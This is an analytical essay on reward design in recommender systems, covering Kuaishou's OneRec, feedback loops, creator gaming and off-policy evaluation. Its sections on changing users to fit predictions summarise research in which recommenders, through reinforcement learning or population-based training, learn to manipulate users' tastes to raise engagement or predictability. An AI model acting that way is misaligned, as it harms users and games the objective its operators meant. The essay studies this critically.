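Suppose the policy is choosing the next part of a code from four options. A, B and C lead to real videos and have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 19%. D leads to no video and has a probability of 1%. The model gives each option a score $z$, which it converts into a probability $\pi$. If a video that uses option B earns a negative advantage, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the scores by

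$$\Delta z_B = -\eta\,(1-\pi_B), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,\pi_j \quad \text{for every other option } j$$

A gains the most probability because it was already the most probable option. With a step size of 1, two penalties on B and two on C, applied in turn, leave A with 98.8%, B with 0.7%, C with 0.4% and D with 0.1%. Training reduces B from 30 times as probable as D, the invalid option, to seven times, and C from 19 times to four.

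This matters because OneRec generates up to 512 codes per request, so it has to go far down the list, where real and invalid codes have become hard to tell apart. It would hardly matter if the system needed only its best code. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent the problem, because some videos in each group will always score below the group's average and earn a negative advantage.

To fix this, the team added a *format reward*. They picked five of every 128 generated codes, gave the valid ones an advantage of 1, and dropped the invalid ones rather than penalising them, because a penalty would squeeze the remaining options again. When they picked the five most probable codes, those soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell, apparently because the model learned to be correct only for the codes checked in training. When they picked five at random, overall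 validity climbed steadily to 95%. The format reward also increased app stay time by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%.

Kuaishou met the problem again a year later in a model that writes out its reasoning before making recommendations. The reward in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), also by the OneRec Team, is a fixed rule based on whether the user chose the generated item. Nearly all attempts miss, so the team gave misses less weight in training. Without that change, the model tended to generate more invalid codes and its recommendations got worse.

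### Content farms

A large share of Kuaishou's creators run what the company calls viral content farms, which mostly post repurposed and clipped videos of uneven quality. OneRec showed these videos significantly more often than the old system did, unless a separate filter removed them afterwards. The OneRec team changed the reward itself by setting a target share $f$ for these videos and multiplying their P-Score by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever the actual share exceeds $f$. This cut exposure to content-farm videos by 9.59% and left watch time and stay time stable.

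The P-Score probably predicted correctly that people would watch these videos, so this looks like the problem of clickbait in the logs, where the proxy was already wrong inside its training range. The farms probably had not adapted to OneRec, which at first reached only a small part of the audience. The fix works only because Kuaishou can already identify content-farm videos and has decided how many of them it wants. Poor videos of a kind that nobody has labelled would keep their full reward. The team don't publish how much content-farm exposure had risen, so the 9.59% can't be compared with that rise.

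### Rewards taken from what users did

The OneRec Team gave two reasons for moving away from the reward model in OneRec-V2. Generating and scoring hundreds of videos takes a lot of compute, so the first version could do it for only 1% of users, and a policy can learn to exploit errors in the scores. The new version uses people's real reactions to the videos they were shown. Play time is the most plentiful of these signals, but it favours long videos, so the team adjust for length, which they call *duration-aware reward shaping*.

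They sort each user's past videos into groups of similar length, with each group covering a wider range than the one before. If the ranges double, one group holds videos of 32 to 64 seconds and the next holds videos of 64 to 128 seconds. A video that the user played for $p_i$ seconds then gets the score

$$q_i = \frac{\text{past videos of similar length that the user played for } p_i \text{ seconds or less}}{\text{all past videos of similar length}}$$

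Suppose a user plays 50 seconds of a one-minute video and two minutes of a ten-minute one. She has previously watched 20 videos of about one minute and played 18 of them for 50 seconds or less, so the short video scores 0.9. She has also watched 20 videos of about ten minutes and played 8 of them for two minutes or less, so the long video scores 0.4, although she spent more time on it.

Videos in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1, unless the user pressed "dislike". Disliked videos get −1, and training ignores the rest, including videos that users swiped away after two seconds.

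Penalties could make this training unstable. In the usual update, the push against a disliked video is proportional to one divided by its current probability, so a video at 1% gets a push of size 100. OneRec-V2 trains with GBPO, which cuts that push to about 1. GBPO also avoided breakdowns in later experiments by Zheng and colleagues.

Real feedback removes one source of the prediction gap, because no model has to predict how the user reacted. The team also write that it avoids reward hacking, which seems too strong, because longer viewing than usual is still a proxy reward. A video of a car crash would receive a reward of +1 if someone stared at it for forty seconds and usually spent less time on videos of that length.

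The team then tested whether it mattered which system had recommended the videos that users reacted to. One group trained only on reactions to videos that the old pipeline had chosen. The other also used reactions to OneRec's own choices, with about the same total amount of data. The table shows the changes relative to the first version of OneRec.

| App and training data | App stay time | Watch time | Videos viewed | Comments |
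|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, old pipeline only | +0.165% | +1.054% | −0.901% | −4.982% |
| Kuaishou, OneRec's choices included | +0.227% | +0.648% | +0.716% | +6.392% |
| Kuaishou Lite, old pipeline only | +0.159% | +0.396% | −2.231% | −4.860% |
| Kuaishou Lite, OneRec's choices included | +0.353% | +0.104% | +0.575% | +5.067% |

With only the old pipeline's data, people watched for longer but saw fewer videos, as in the view-through test, and they commented less. Adding OneRec's own choices to the data reversed both falls in both apps. This would be expected if the old pipeline's logs held too few examples of the videos OneRec tends to choose. Retraining a system on its own output is a common remedy when it leaves its training range, but a week of results can't show whether the benefit lasts.

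A direct comparison with the P-Score gave a less clear result. The team trained the same new model with each reward and compared both versions with the first version of OneRec. Stay time in the main app rose by 0.299% with user feedback and by 0.269% with the P-Score, and in Kuaishou Lite by 0.213% and 0.163%. These differences are too small to mean much. The P-Score did far better on interactions, raising comments in the main app by 15.5%, compared with 0.9% for user feedback. If the policy had been exploiting errors in the P-Score on a large scale, the gains in actual comments and likes should have been disappointing. The P-Score combines many reactions and the feedback reward is mostly play time, so the team conclude that each reward improved what it measured.

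Using both rewards together gave stay-time gains between those from each reward alone and a more even spread of interactions, but watch time in Kuaishou Lite fell by 0.4%. The team used only user feedback for the full test to keep the system simple. Over one week on 5% of traffic, OneRec-V2 raised stay time by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in Kuaishou Lite compared with the first version.

### When the new model answers every request

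At busy hours, Kuaishou saves computing power by showing videos stored from a user's earlier requests. In the main tests, OneRec replaced only these stored results, so some of its advantage could have come from fresher recommendations. To check, the team had the old system compute all its recommendations afresh for a further 1% of traffic.

The first version of OneRec raised stay time by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in Kuaishou Lite compared with the ordinary system. Compared with that system running without stored results, it raised stay time by 0.20% and 0.55%, so fresher results accounted for more than half of the original gains. With OneRec, likes in Kuaishou Lite were 1.49% higher than with the ordinary system but 1.71% lower than with the system running without stored results.

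Those gains also depended on the reward model choosing among the generated videos. On its own, the trained policy matched the old system on stay time (+0.01% and +0.06%), and users pressed like 2.0% to 2.6% less often.

For OneRec-V2, the team ran a stricter test in which the model answered every request from 1% of traffic. Compared with the first version, stay time rose by 0.405% in the main app and 0.958% in Kuaishou Lite, and comments rose by 29.2% and 17.0%. But views of *cold-start* videos, new videos with little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. "Cluster density", which appears to measure how much the feed concentrates on similar videos, rose by 11.7% and 7.9%. The team call these trends concerning.

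*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* does not explain the fall, but older pipelines commonly reserve part of the candidate pool for new videos, and a single model that serves every request does not unless someone builds this in. OneRec-V2 also learns from play times, which unseen videos don't have. Each view that a new video loses also leaves one less reaction in the next training set, so the training range for new videos would shrink further if the policy stayed in place.

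Engagement alone would have given the opposite impression, because every engagement measure the team report for the main app rose. The harm to creators would also take more than a week to affect the feed. Newcomers who lose almost half their audience may stop posting, but viewers would notice the missing videos only after months.

Kuaishou deserves some credit for publishing results that reflect badly on its own system, but its A/B tests, like others, are much better at revealing a prediction gap than a value gap. The OneRec Team concede that their rules only link short-term viewing to long-term returns and that the model doesn't optimise long-term value directly. They also chose their settings by comparing watch time and stay time across many live tests, so the winner's curse probably inflates the measured gains from those settings.

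### Limits on the reward in 2026

Later work at Kuaishou limits how far one reward can steer the feed. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into a general part, which learns from everything users were shown, and small add-on modules for goals such as watch time, sharing and new videos. Only the watch-time module uses reinforcement learning. Its updates can't alter the general part, and a KL penalty discourages large departures from that part's predictions. Each module fills a fixed quota of the candidate pool, so a watch-time reward can no longer crowd out new videos at that stage.

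In a live test, this design raised the cold-start measure by 2.09% and time in the app by 0.37%, and 0.19% more users were still active on day seven. The test had a different baseline from the one in which cold-start views fell by 44.7%, so it is unclear from the 2.09% gain how much of that loss the quotas would recover.

Another approach leaves the trained model alone and applies the reward while it generates a code. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, prove that the best trade-off between reward and distance from the original model is

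$$Q(j) \propto P(j)\,e^{R(j)/\beta}$$

where $P(j)$ is the original probability of option $j$, $R(j)$ its predicted reward and $\beta$ the price of moving away. Suppose one option has a probability of 0.6 and no reward, and another has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$ their weights are 0.60 and 0.27, so the first stays ahead. With $\beta = 0.5$ the second overtakes it, at 0.74. Engineers can therefore turn the optimisation pressure down without retraining, but they still need to know when the reward has stopped tracking what they want.

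The reasoning model from June 2026 builds variety into the reward. Because a user's interests can span several categories, the OneRec Team multiply the reward for a correct item by

$$\frac{m-1}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of codes generated from one line of reasoning and $m$ is the number of different first parts among them. If all eight codes in a set come from the same broad cluster, even a correct one earns nothing. In offline tests this helped most when the model had to find many relevant items instead of one. The team also warn that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's output on a small set of items it is confident about. To counter this, they tried a further stage of training in which the model imitates correct recommendations collected from several specialised versions of itself. That generally improved long lists more than the single top recommendation.

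Kuaishou has since run a system based on the reasoning model in part of its advertising for local services. In a ten-day test on 5% of traffic, the full set-up raised impressions by 10.3% and revenue by 8.2%, according to *OneReason Technical Report*. Impressions and revenue are even weaker measures of user value than watch time.

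## Whether regular retraining brings the signal back into range

When Kuaishou trained OneRec-V2 on users' reactions to the model's own recommendations as well as the old pipeline's, video views and comments both recovered. Results like this support a serious objection to worrying about training ranges. A feed may leave the training range for a while, but platforms constantly refit their models on fresh logs, so the range soon grows to include what the new policy shows.

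The objection that regular retraining brings the signal back into range rests on four assumptions. Updates must arrive before the feed does much harm, and the logs must cover the cases the model gets wrong. Logged reactions must reflect what the recommendations are worth to users. Users and creators must change little between updates, because otherwise each new model is trained on data about people and posts that have already changed.

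### What fresh logs repair

The updates are fast. *WeiPS* (2020), which describes a system for continuous training, names ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Weibo as companies that update their recommenders as users react. *Monolith* (2022) feeds reactions back into training in real time, on the grounds that a user's interests can change from one minute to the next. The schedule in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) makes small adjustments within the hour, synchronises the whole model every hour, and leaves full retraining for occasions such as a new model design, days or weeks apart.

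Regular retraining is fast enough for single items. Suppose a model predicts that 12% of viewers will like a clip, but only 3% do. After 1,000 views, the standard error of the measured rate is about half a percentage point, so the next update can correct the prediction. Changes in viewing habits, however, take months to observe. If a feed changed in January, an update in March can't include the reactions of people in their sixth month of heavier viewing.

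Even for single items, retraining corrects an overestimate only after the ranker has shown the clip, and the ranker then promotes the next overestimated one. In the earlier example with normal noise and 1,000 candidates, the top post is overestimated by about 2.3 standard deviations and the runner-up by about 2.1. The large errors would eventually run out in a fixed catalogue, but new posts arriving every minute keep adding more.

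Retraining also corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Suppose two new clips each have a true like rate of 10%, and the feed shows each to 20 people, then always shows the one with the higher recorded rate. If one clip gets five likes by luck, the feed shows it more, and its recorded rate falls back towards 10%. If one clip gets no likes and the other gets at least one, the first never appears again, and retraining on the logs cannot change its score. This happens to one of the two clips in about 21% of cases. Real rankers use more information than a raw like rate, but retraining still corrects their scores only for what they show.

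Retraining would work very well if platforms could measure user value, but their logs usually don't record it. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to 30 minutes of viewing, the imaginary platform could record value exactly. If its users moved up to between 30 and 50 minutes a day and an engineer refitted the line to those logs, its slope would be exactly zero. The optimiser would then stop adding minutes, close to the true peak. A real platform's logs would show only that people had watched for 50 minutes, which is the result the platform was optimising for.

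### Two equally good clips

The assumption that the logs cover the model's mistakes can also fail because the model's past choices determine what the logs contain. Suppose that clips A and B each appeal to 10% of viewers, and on the first day the feed happens to show A 5,200 times and B 4,800 times. Each night the recommender learns what share of the day's likes each clip received. The next day it shows each clip in proportion to the square of its share, which favours the leader. A generative recommender behaves like this if engineers set it to pick its more probable outputs more often than it learned to. The table leaves out chance variation in the number of likes.

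| Day | Views of A | Views of B | Total likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,200 | 4,800 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5,399 | 4,601 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 5,794 | 4,206 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 6,548 | 3,452 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 7,826 | 2,174 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 9,283 | 717 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 9,941 | 59 | 1,000 |

Daily retraining drives this process, which doesn't show up in the total number of likes. A worse clip can also take over the feed. If 10% of viewers like clip A and 11% like clip B, A still takes over as long as it starts with more than 54.8% of the views.

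Dividing likes by views stops the loop, because both clips then score 10%. Platforms that predict the chance of a like for each showing, as X does, avoid this simple version of the loop. But dividing by views helps only if showing a clip does not change how much people like it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, drop that condition. They write a user's interest in every item at time $t$ as a list of numbers $\mu_t$ and call the loop *degenerate* if the list can end up arbitrarily far from where it began:

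$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty$$

For an item that the system keeps showing, mild conditions are enough. When interest is above some level, it must always have a chance of rising further, and when it is below that level, it must always have a chance of falling further. This can happen if clicking an item makes the next click more likely and ignoring it makes it less appealing.

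In one simulation, a recommender shows one user five items at a time, and each click or non-click slightly changes the user's interest in that item. A recommender that always knew the user's exact interests pushed them to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks while trying out uncertain items. Only a recommender that knew in advance which interests would change most quickly was faster. Recommending at random was slowest but did not prevent the drift. In this simulation, the accuracy that retraining is supposed to provide made the drift faster.

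Jiang and colleagues found that adding new items helps, provided the pool grows at least in proportion to time, because the system can limit how often it repeats any one item. Random exploration is less reliable because it can also uncover the items that reinforce themselves fastest. The simulation has a single user, treats items as independent, and assumes that interests reinforce themselves. The researchers note that field studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether interests narrow, and they argue that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a drift that depends on the user.

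### Creators who produce for the metric

Creators also respond to what a ranking rewards, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a game in which each creator makes one post and decides how much quality and how much *gaming*, such as a sensational headline, to put into it. Both raise engagement. Gaming takes less effort for the same gain, but it makes the post worse for the user, whereas quality makes it better. The platform shows each user the post with the highest engagement score among those the user values at least as much as doing something else. A creator's payoff is 1 if the post is shown and 0 otherwise, minus the effort of making it.

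In their Twitter example, a post with quality $q$ and gaming $g$ has

$$\text{value} = q - \frac{g}{t} + \alpha, \qquad \text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \gamma g$$

where $t$ is the user's tolerance for gaming, $\alpha$ is the value of a post that took no effort, and $\gamma$ is the cost of gaming relative to quality. Take two creators, with $t = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and free gaming ($\gamma = 0$). A creator with quality $q$ can add gaming of up to $q + 1$ before users refuse the post, and since it costs nothing, both creators add all of it. Quality then decides who wins. In equilibrium each creator chooses a quality at random between 0 and 1, and users see the better of the two.

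| Platform ranks by | Average quality | Average gaming | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are alike and posts made without effort have positive value, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement but leaves users no better off than if they did something else. They also prove that, under the same conditions, users would be better off with random recommendations, even though creators would then make no effort.

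The platform in this model scores engagement without error, as if it had retrained perfectly on every post, so all the harm comes from the value gap. Engagement would also pass a check on whether it rises with quality, because posts with more gaming are at least as high in quality. Creators need the extra quality to keep users from refusing heavily gamed posts.

Making gaming harder can lower quality. If gaming takes half as much effort as quality in the example, the average quality that users see falls from 0.67 to 0.14, because creators still have to game to win and have less effort left for quality. The paper cites this as a reason to publish ranking formulas, as X has done, so that creators waste less effort working them out. But average quality and value to the user can move in opposite directions. In the example, value to the user rises slightly, from 0 to 0.08, because some posts contain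 less gaming.

The results change when users differ in how much gaming they tolerate. With many distinct groups of users, creators each aim at one group and invest little. Ranking by engagement can then give a platform less engagement than ranking by quality. With two groups, engagement ranking can be better or worse for users than random recommendations.

Evidence for the model from real posts is thin. The paper used a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, and measured gaming by readers' ratings of how angry an author seemed and quality by the number of likes. The two were weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Among non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Likes are also an engagement signal, and whether they measure quality is the question in dispute.

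The model also leaves out deception. Its users know what a post is worth before they open it, so they never end up worse off than if they had done something else. Real clickbait works by hiding that information, which suggests that the model understates the harm.

### Changing the user to fit the prediction

A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve by modelling its users better or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. A feed of inflammatory news might drive moderate readers away, or it might make the remaining readers more interested in inflammatory news. Either way, the model would be more accurate after the next round of training. The signal would look well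 inside its range because the audience had shifted towards users for whom it worked.

The shift can happen without any incentive to cause it. A learner that optimises only the present step gains nothing from changing tomorrow's users. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a learner behaves as if it did not exist, and they tested how easily a change in training could reveal one. In one test, a program predicts two numbers that average zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training almost always produced the accurate prediction. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to predict less accurately now to make the next task easier. Platforms that run many versions of a ranking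 and keep the one with the best results do something similar, although Krueger and colleagues did not test one.

They also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article raises interest in similar articles and readers who dislike the selection use the service less. Population-based training improved predictions faster and also changed readers' interests further and faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The researchers built the shift into the environment, so the experiment shows only that the choice of training method can increase it. Rotating the copies of the model between separate groups of users largely removed the incentive in the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender.

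In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared a recommender that maximised engagement at each step with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise it over ten steps. Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that suit what the feed offers. Engagement under changed tastes is weak evidence of whether the user welcomed the change, so the researchers also scored each user's choices against the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations.

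| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises each step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises all ten steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises all ten steps and the two other scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that made them more predictable. Judged by users' original tastes, the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value. Including the other two scores in the objective prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

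A platform cannot observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one, the long-term recommender, estimating its score by users' starting tastes at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

The simulation is designed to favour manipulation, because some tastes make users' choices more predictable and the recommender can steer users towards those tastes. Together, the two papers show that the incentive exists and that standard training methods can lead a recommender to act on it when users' tastes are changeable enough. Neither shows manipulation of real people, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that its extent in practice had not yet been measured. Measuring it is hard because the logs look similar whether a feed reveals an existing taste or creates a new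 one. In both cases, the user sees more of a subject and then clicks on it more.

### A campaign whose effect outlasted it

A randomised experiment on a live feed has this ambiguity. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get people off the app at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds urging viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the other 90%.

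The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total time in the app by 2.18% during the week it ran. About 18% of treated users received a reminder clip, compared with 2% of other users. If the whole effect came through the clips, one clip nearly doubled late-night use among the people who received it because of the boost. That is a startlingly large effect for one short video, and a reason to replicate the result.

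The gains continued after the platform removed the boost. Late-night use was still 3.6% to 6.9% higher over the next eight weeks, and total use was about 1% higher for six weeks. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed does not rank, did not change. For weeks, subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity content, such as games, anime and sport, made up a larger share of recommendations, while news and cars made up a smaller share.

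Luo and colleagues attribute this to retraining. They argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and so rarely showed them any. Ordinary logs then held too little evidence to change the estimate, a state they call an *inaction zone*. The campaign altered at most one in 400 of the videos a user saw each day, but users' reactions gave the system enough evidence to update. On this reading, the model's estimate of users' tastes improved while the tastes themselves stayed the same. Retraining therefore worked as its defenders claim, but only after the campaign had added videos that the recommender would not have selected.

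The researchers could not observe the recommender's updates and inferred them from changes in the feed. Some of their evidence fits the account well. Subjects closer to celebrity entertainment gained more recommendations, whereas the share of recommended videos that people watched rose across nearly all subjects. An advertising effect would more likely have concentrated that second rise in subjects related to celebrities. Other evidence is weaker. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in share over the eight weeks after the campaign, against 3.9% for games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people wanted more celebrities. The differences supporting the prediction that users with a moderate history of celebrity recommendations would respond most are not statistically significant. The study also cannot rule out that the campaign made people more attached to the app or started a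 late-night habit, in which case it changed users as well as the model's predictions about them.

The direction of the change matters more to the objection than which of these readings is right. The platform had decided that less late-night viewing would be better for its users, but the system learned from their reactions to increase it. The logs recorded longer viewing as success, and the study did not include questions about how users slept or whether they were glad of the extra time.

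## Testing from logged data whether a new ranking leaves the known range

The platform behind the bedtime campaign learned what its boosted clips would do by showing them to users. Engineers would rather test a new ranking on old logs before anyone sees it. *Off-policy evaluation* attempts this by estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calls it a key tool for recommender systems. The same calculation gives a rough measure of how well the logs cover the new ranking.

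### Reweighting old impressions

Suppose a video app has logged 10,000 impressions, where an impression is one clip shown once to one user. Assume all users are alike and there are only two kinds of clip, woodworking and familiar. The old policy shows woodworking clips 1% of the time, and a proposed policy would raise that to 90.1%. In the logs, 990 of the 9,900 familiar impressions (10%) and 12 of the 100 woodworking impressions (12%) led to a like.

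The *importance weight* of an impression is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would show that item to that user, divided by the probability under the logging policy $\pi_0$:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid u_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid u_i)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the user and $y_i$ the item in impression $i$. A familiar clip has a weight of 0.099/0.99, or 0.1, and a woodworking clip has a weight of 0.901/0.01, or 90.1. The standard estimator, *inverse propensity scoring*, multiplies each logged reward $r_i$ by its weight and takes the average:

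$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i$$

The 990 likes for familiar clips count for 0.1 each and the 12 likes for woodworking count for 90.1 each. The estimated like rate under the new policy is 11.8%, compared with 10.0% in the logs. The calculation uses people's actual reactions instead of a reward model, so errors in such a model cannot distort it.

However, almost the whole estimate comes from 12 likes. If three of those viewers had not pressed the button, the estimate would be 9.1% and the new policy would look worse than the old one. The *effective sample size* measures this weakness:

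$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(9{,}900 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 90.1)^2}{9{,}900 \times 0.1^2 + 100 \times 90.1^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{811{,}900} \approx 123$$

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019), which draws on a deployed system, describes the effective sample size as the number of full-information examples that the logs can provide. The 10,000 logged impressions are worth about as much as 123 collected under the new policy. The standard error of the estimate is about 3 percentage points, ten times what 10,000 impressions from the new policy would give.

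A platform can make the effective sample size as large as it likes by collecting more logs, but the size as a share of the logs, 1.2% here, stays the same. The share is therefore a better sign of how far the new ranking departs from the old one, though it is still only a rough warning. In the benchmark *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), making the logging policy less random did little harm when it favoured the same options as the new policy. When the two policies favoured different options, less randomness shrank the effective sample, and the proportion of set-ups where the estimate was typically more than 10% off rose from 8% to 32%. The effective sample size helped to rank risk across different logging situations but not within a single one, which is all an engineer normally has.

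The effective sample size can also reach its maximum when the logs cover only half of the new feed. Suppose the new policy gives half its slots to clips the old policy never showed, and divides the other half among the old clips in the old proportions. Every logged impression then has a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000.

### Items the old policy never showed

In that example, the never-shown clips appear in no logged impression, so they add nothing to the sum, as if their reward were zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call an item *unsupported* for a user if the logging policy had no chance of showing it. They prove that the estimate is off by exactly the reward the new policy would earn on unsupported items. If users would like the never-shown clips 10% of the time, the estimate is 5 percentage points too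 low, and more logs from the same policy would not correct this.

The error can make a new policy look worse or better, depending on how the platform scores rewards. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, as they might if the platform only counts complaints. The estimator then gives the best possible reward, 0, to everything the logs don't cover. Sachdeva and colleagues consider a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7 that puts 60% of its choices on items the logs don't cover. If each of those items really earns −1, they account for −0.6 of the bad policy's value. The estimator leaves them out and scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one, however much data there is. A feed that penalises reports and "not interested" presses, as X's does, would have this problem with the negative part of its score, because posts nobody has seen have no complaints.

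The logged weights can be used to check whether the new policy chooses unsupported items, because on average they should equal 1 minus the share of its choices that fall on such items. In the example with half the slots on never-shown clips, the average is 0.5. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking this average alongside the effective sample size and the width of the confidence interval. The average is unreliable when a few weights are very large. In the woodworking example, where every clip has support, the average has a standard error of about 0.09, so an engineer could not tell that policy from one with a tenth of its choices on unsupported clips.

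Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to train a policy on logs with such gaps. The first bans unsupported items. The second assigns them a reward, either the lowest possible value or a model's prediction. The third limits how often the new policy may choose them, measured by the average weight. The researchers simulated logs from a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card records, and removed more and more options from the logging policy. Banning items did badly, probably because it often ruled out the best option. Filling in predicted rewards worked well until the researchers gave the prediction model fewer input features. Limiting how often the policy chose unsupported items was competitive in most settings and did not depend on a prediction model, and the researchers recommend it for practical use.

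None of these methods provides information about the missing items. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, propose running live trials only on the unsupported items and using the logs for everything else, which keeps the number of trials small. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* addresses how a firm should choose what to show now so that it can evaluate later policies. The firm wants varied data, but collecting it can make the feed worse for users.

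Missing support is probably normal for a large feed. A ranker that sorts by score, as X's mostly does, shows each post to a given user at a given moment with probability one or zero. Every post below the cutoff is unsupported unless the platform adds randomness or treats changes in the ranking over time as if they were random.

### Lists, sessions and months

So far, each weight has belonged to one item. When the action is a whole list, there are about $10^{30}$ ways to fill ten places in order from 1,000 candidates, so almost every list a new ranking produces is one the old ranking never produced. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, note that reward models often beat weighting on real ranking problems for this reason, and that they do not need the logging probabilities. Weighting becomes workable for lists if we assume that each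 item contributes separately to the list's value, but that assumption removes the effect an engineer would want to check, such as how people react to the fifteenth football clip in a row.

The weights for successive clips multiply over a whole visit. Suppose the new policy is close enough to the old one that the effective sample size for any single clip is 90% of the logs. If the choices are independent, the effective sample size falls to $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, for visits of 20 clips and to 0.2% for visits of 60. For a month at 30 clips a day, it is practically zero. A small change to each choice is therefore enough to take a feed out of range at the habit level, where the estimator can't evaluate its effects.

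Medical researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tested stroke treatment policies that a reinforcement learning system had learned from a registry. For one policy, the records of 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 94, or 0.21%, whereas a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest multiplied weight was close to $10^{15}$.

A *doubly robust* estimator combines both approaches. It starts from a reward model's predictions and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors on logged items. This reduces the noise, and the estimate is accurate if either the weights or the model is accurate. For unsupported items, however, there are no logged errors to correct, as Sachdeva and colleagues point out, so the estimate is just the reward model's prediction. It therefore can't be used to check whether the reward model is accurate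 on those items.

### How YouTube corrected for its old recommenders

Importance weights can also correct the training of a new policy. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes doing this for a system that picked candidate videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside each video. REINFORCE is a form of reinforcement learning that makes each choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The reward combined users' activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. YouTube could not update the policy while users watched, so the system learned from the logs of several earlier recommenders.

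Without a correction, the new policy is biased towards items that the old one showed often. In a simulation with ten items, each item's reward equals its number, from 1 to 10, and the logging policy shows the worst items most often. Plain REINFORCE settles on a policy that shows each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the logs, so it shows item 10, the best one, 4.5% of the time, the same as item 1. Multiplying every update by the importance weight makes the policy settle on item 10 regardless of how often the logging policy showed each item, provided that it showed item 10 sometimes.

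YouTube did not know the logging probabilities. Many systems contributed to the logs, the team did not control all of them, and some always picked the same video in the same situation. The team therefore trained part of the network to predict which video the mixture of old systems would show a given user. They argue that if one system always picks video A and another always picks B, the mixture behaves as if it chose between A and B at random. That is reasonable if the two systems serve similar users in similar situations, but otherwise the weights also reflect differences between the users.

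Two simplifications made the method practical. The team kept only the weight of the current choice and dropped the weights of later ones, which would have multiplied as described above. They also assumed that a user engages with at most one video in a list and that the others don't affect its value. If the system draws $K$ videos, each with probability $\pi(a)$ of being video $a$, the chance that $a$ appears is $1-(1-\pi(a))^K$. The update for $a$ then gets an extra factor of

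$$K\,(1-\pi(a))^{K-1}$$

With $K=16$, the factor is 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.1% and 0.08 for one with a probability of 30%. Training therefore strongly raises a good video's probability until the video is likely to make the list, and then mostly raises the probabilities of other videos.

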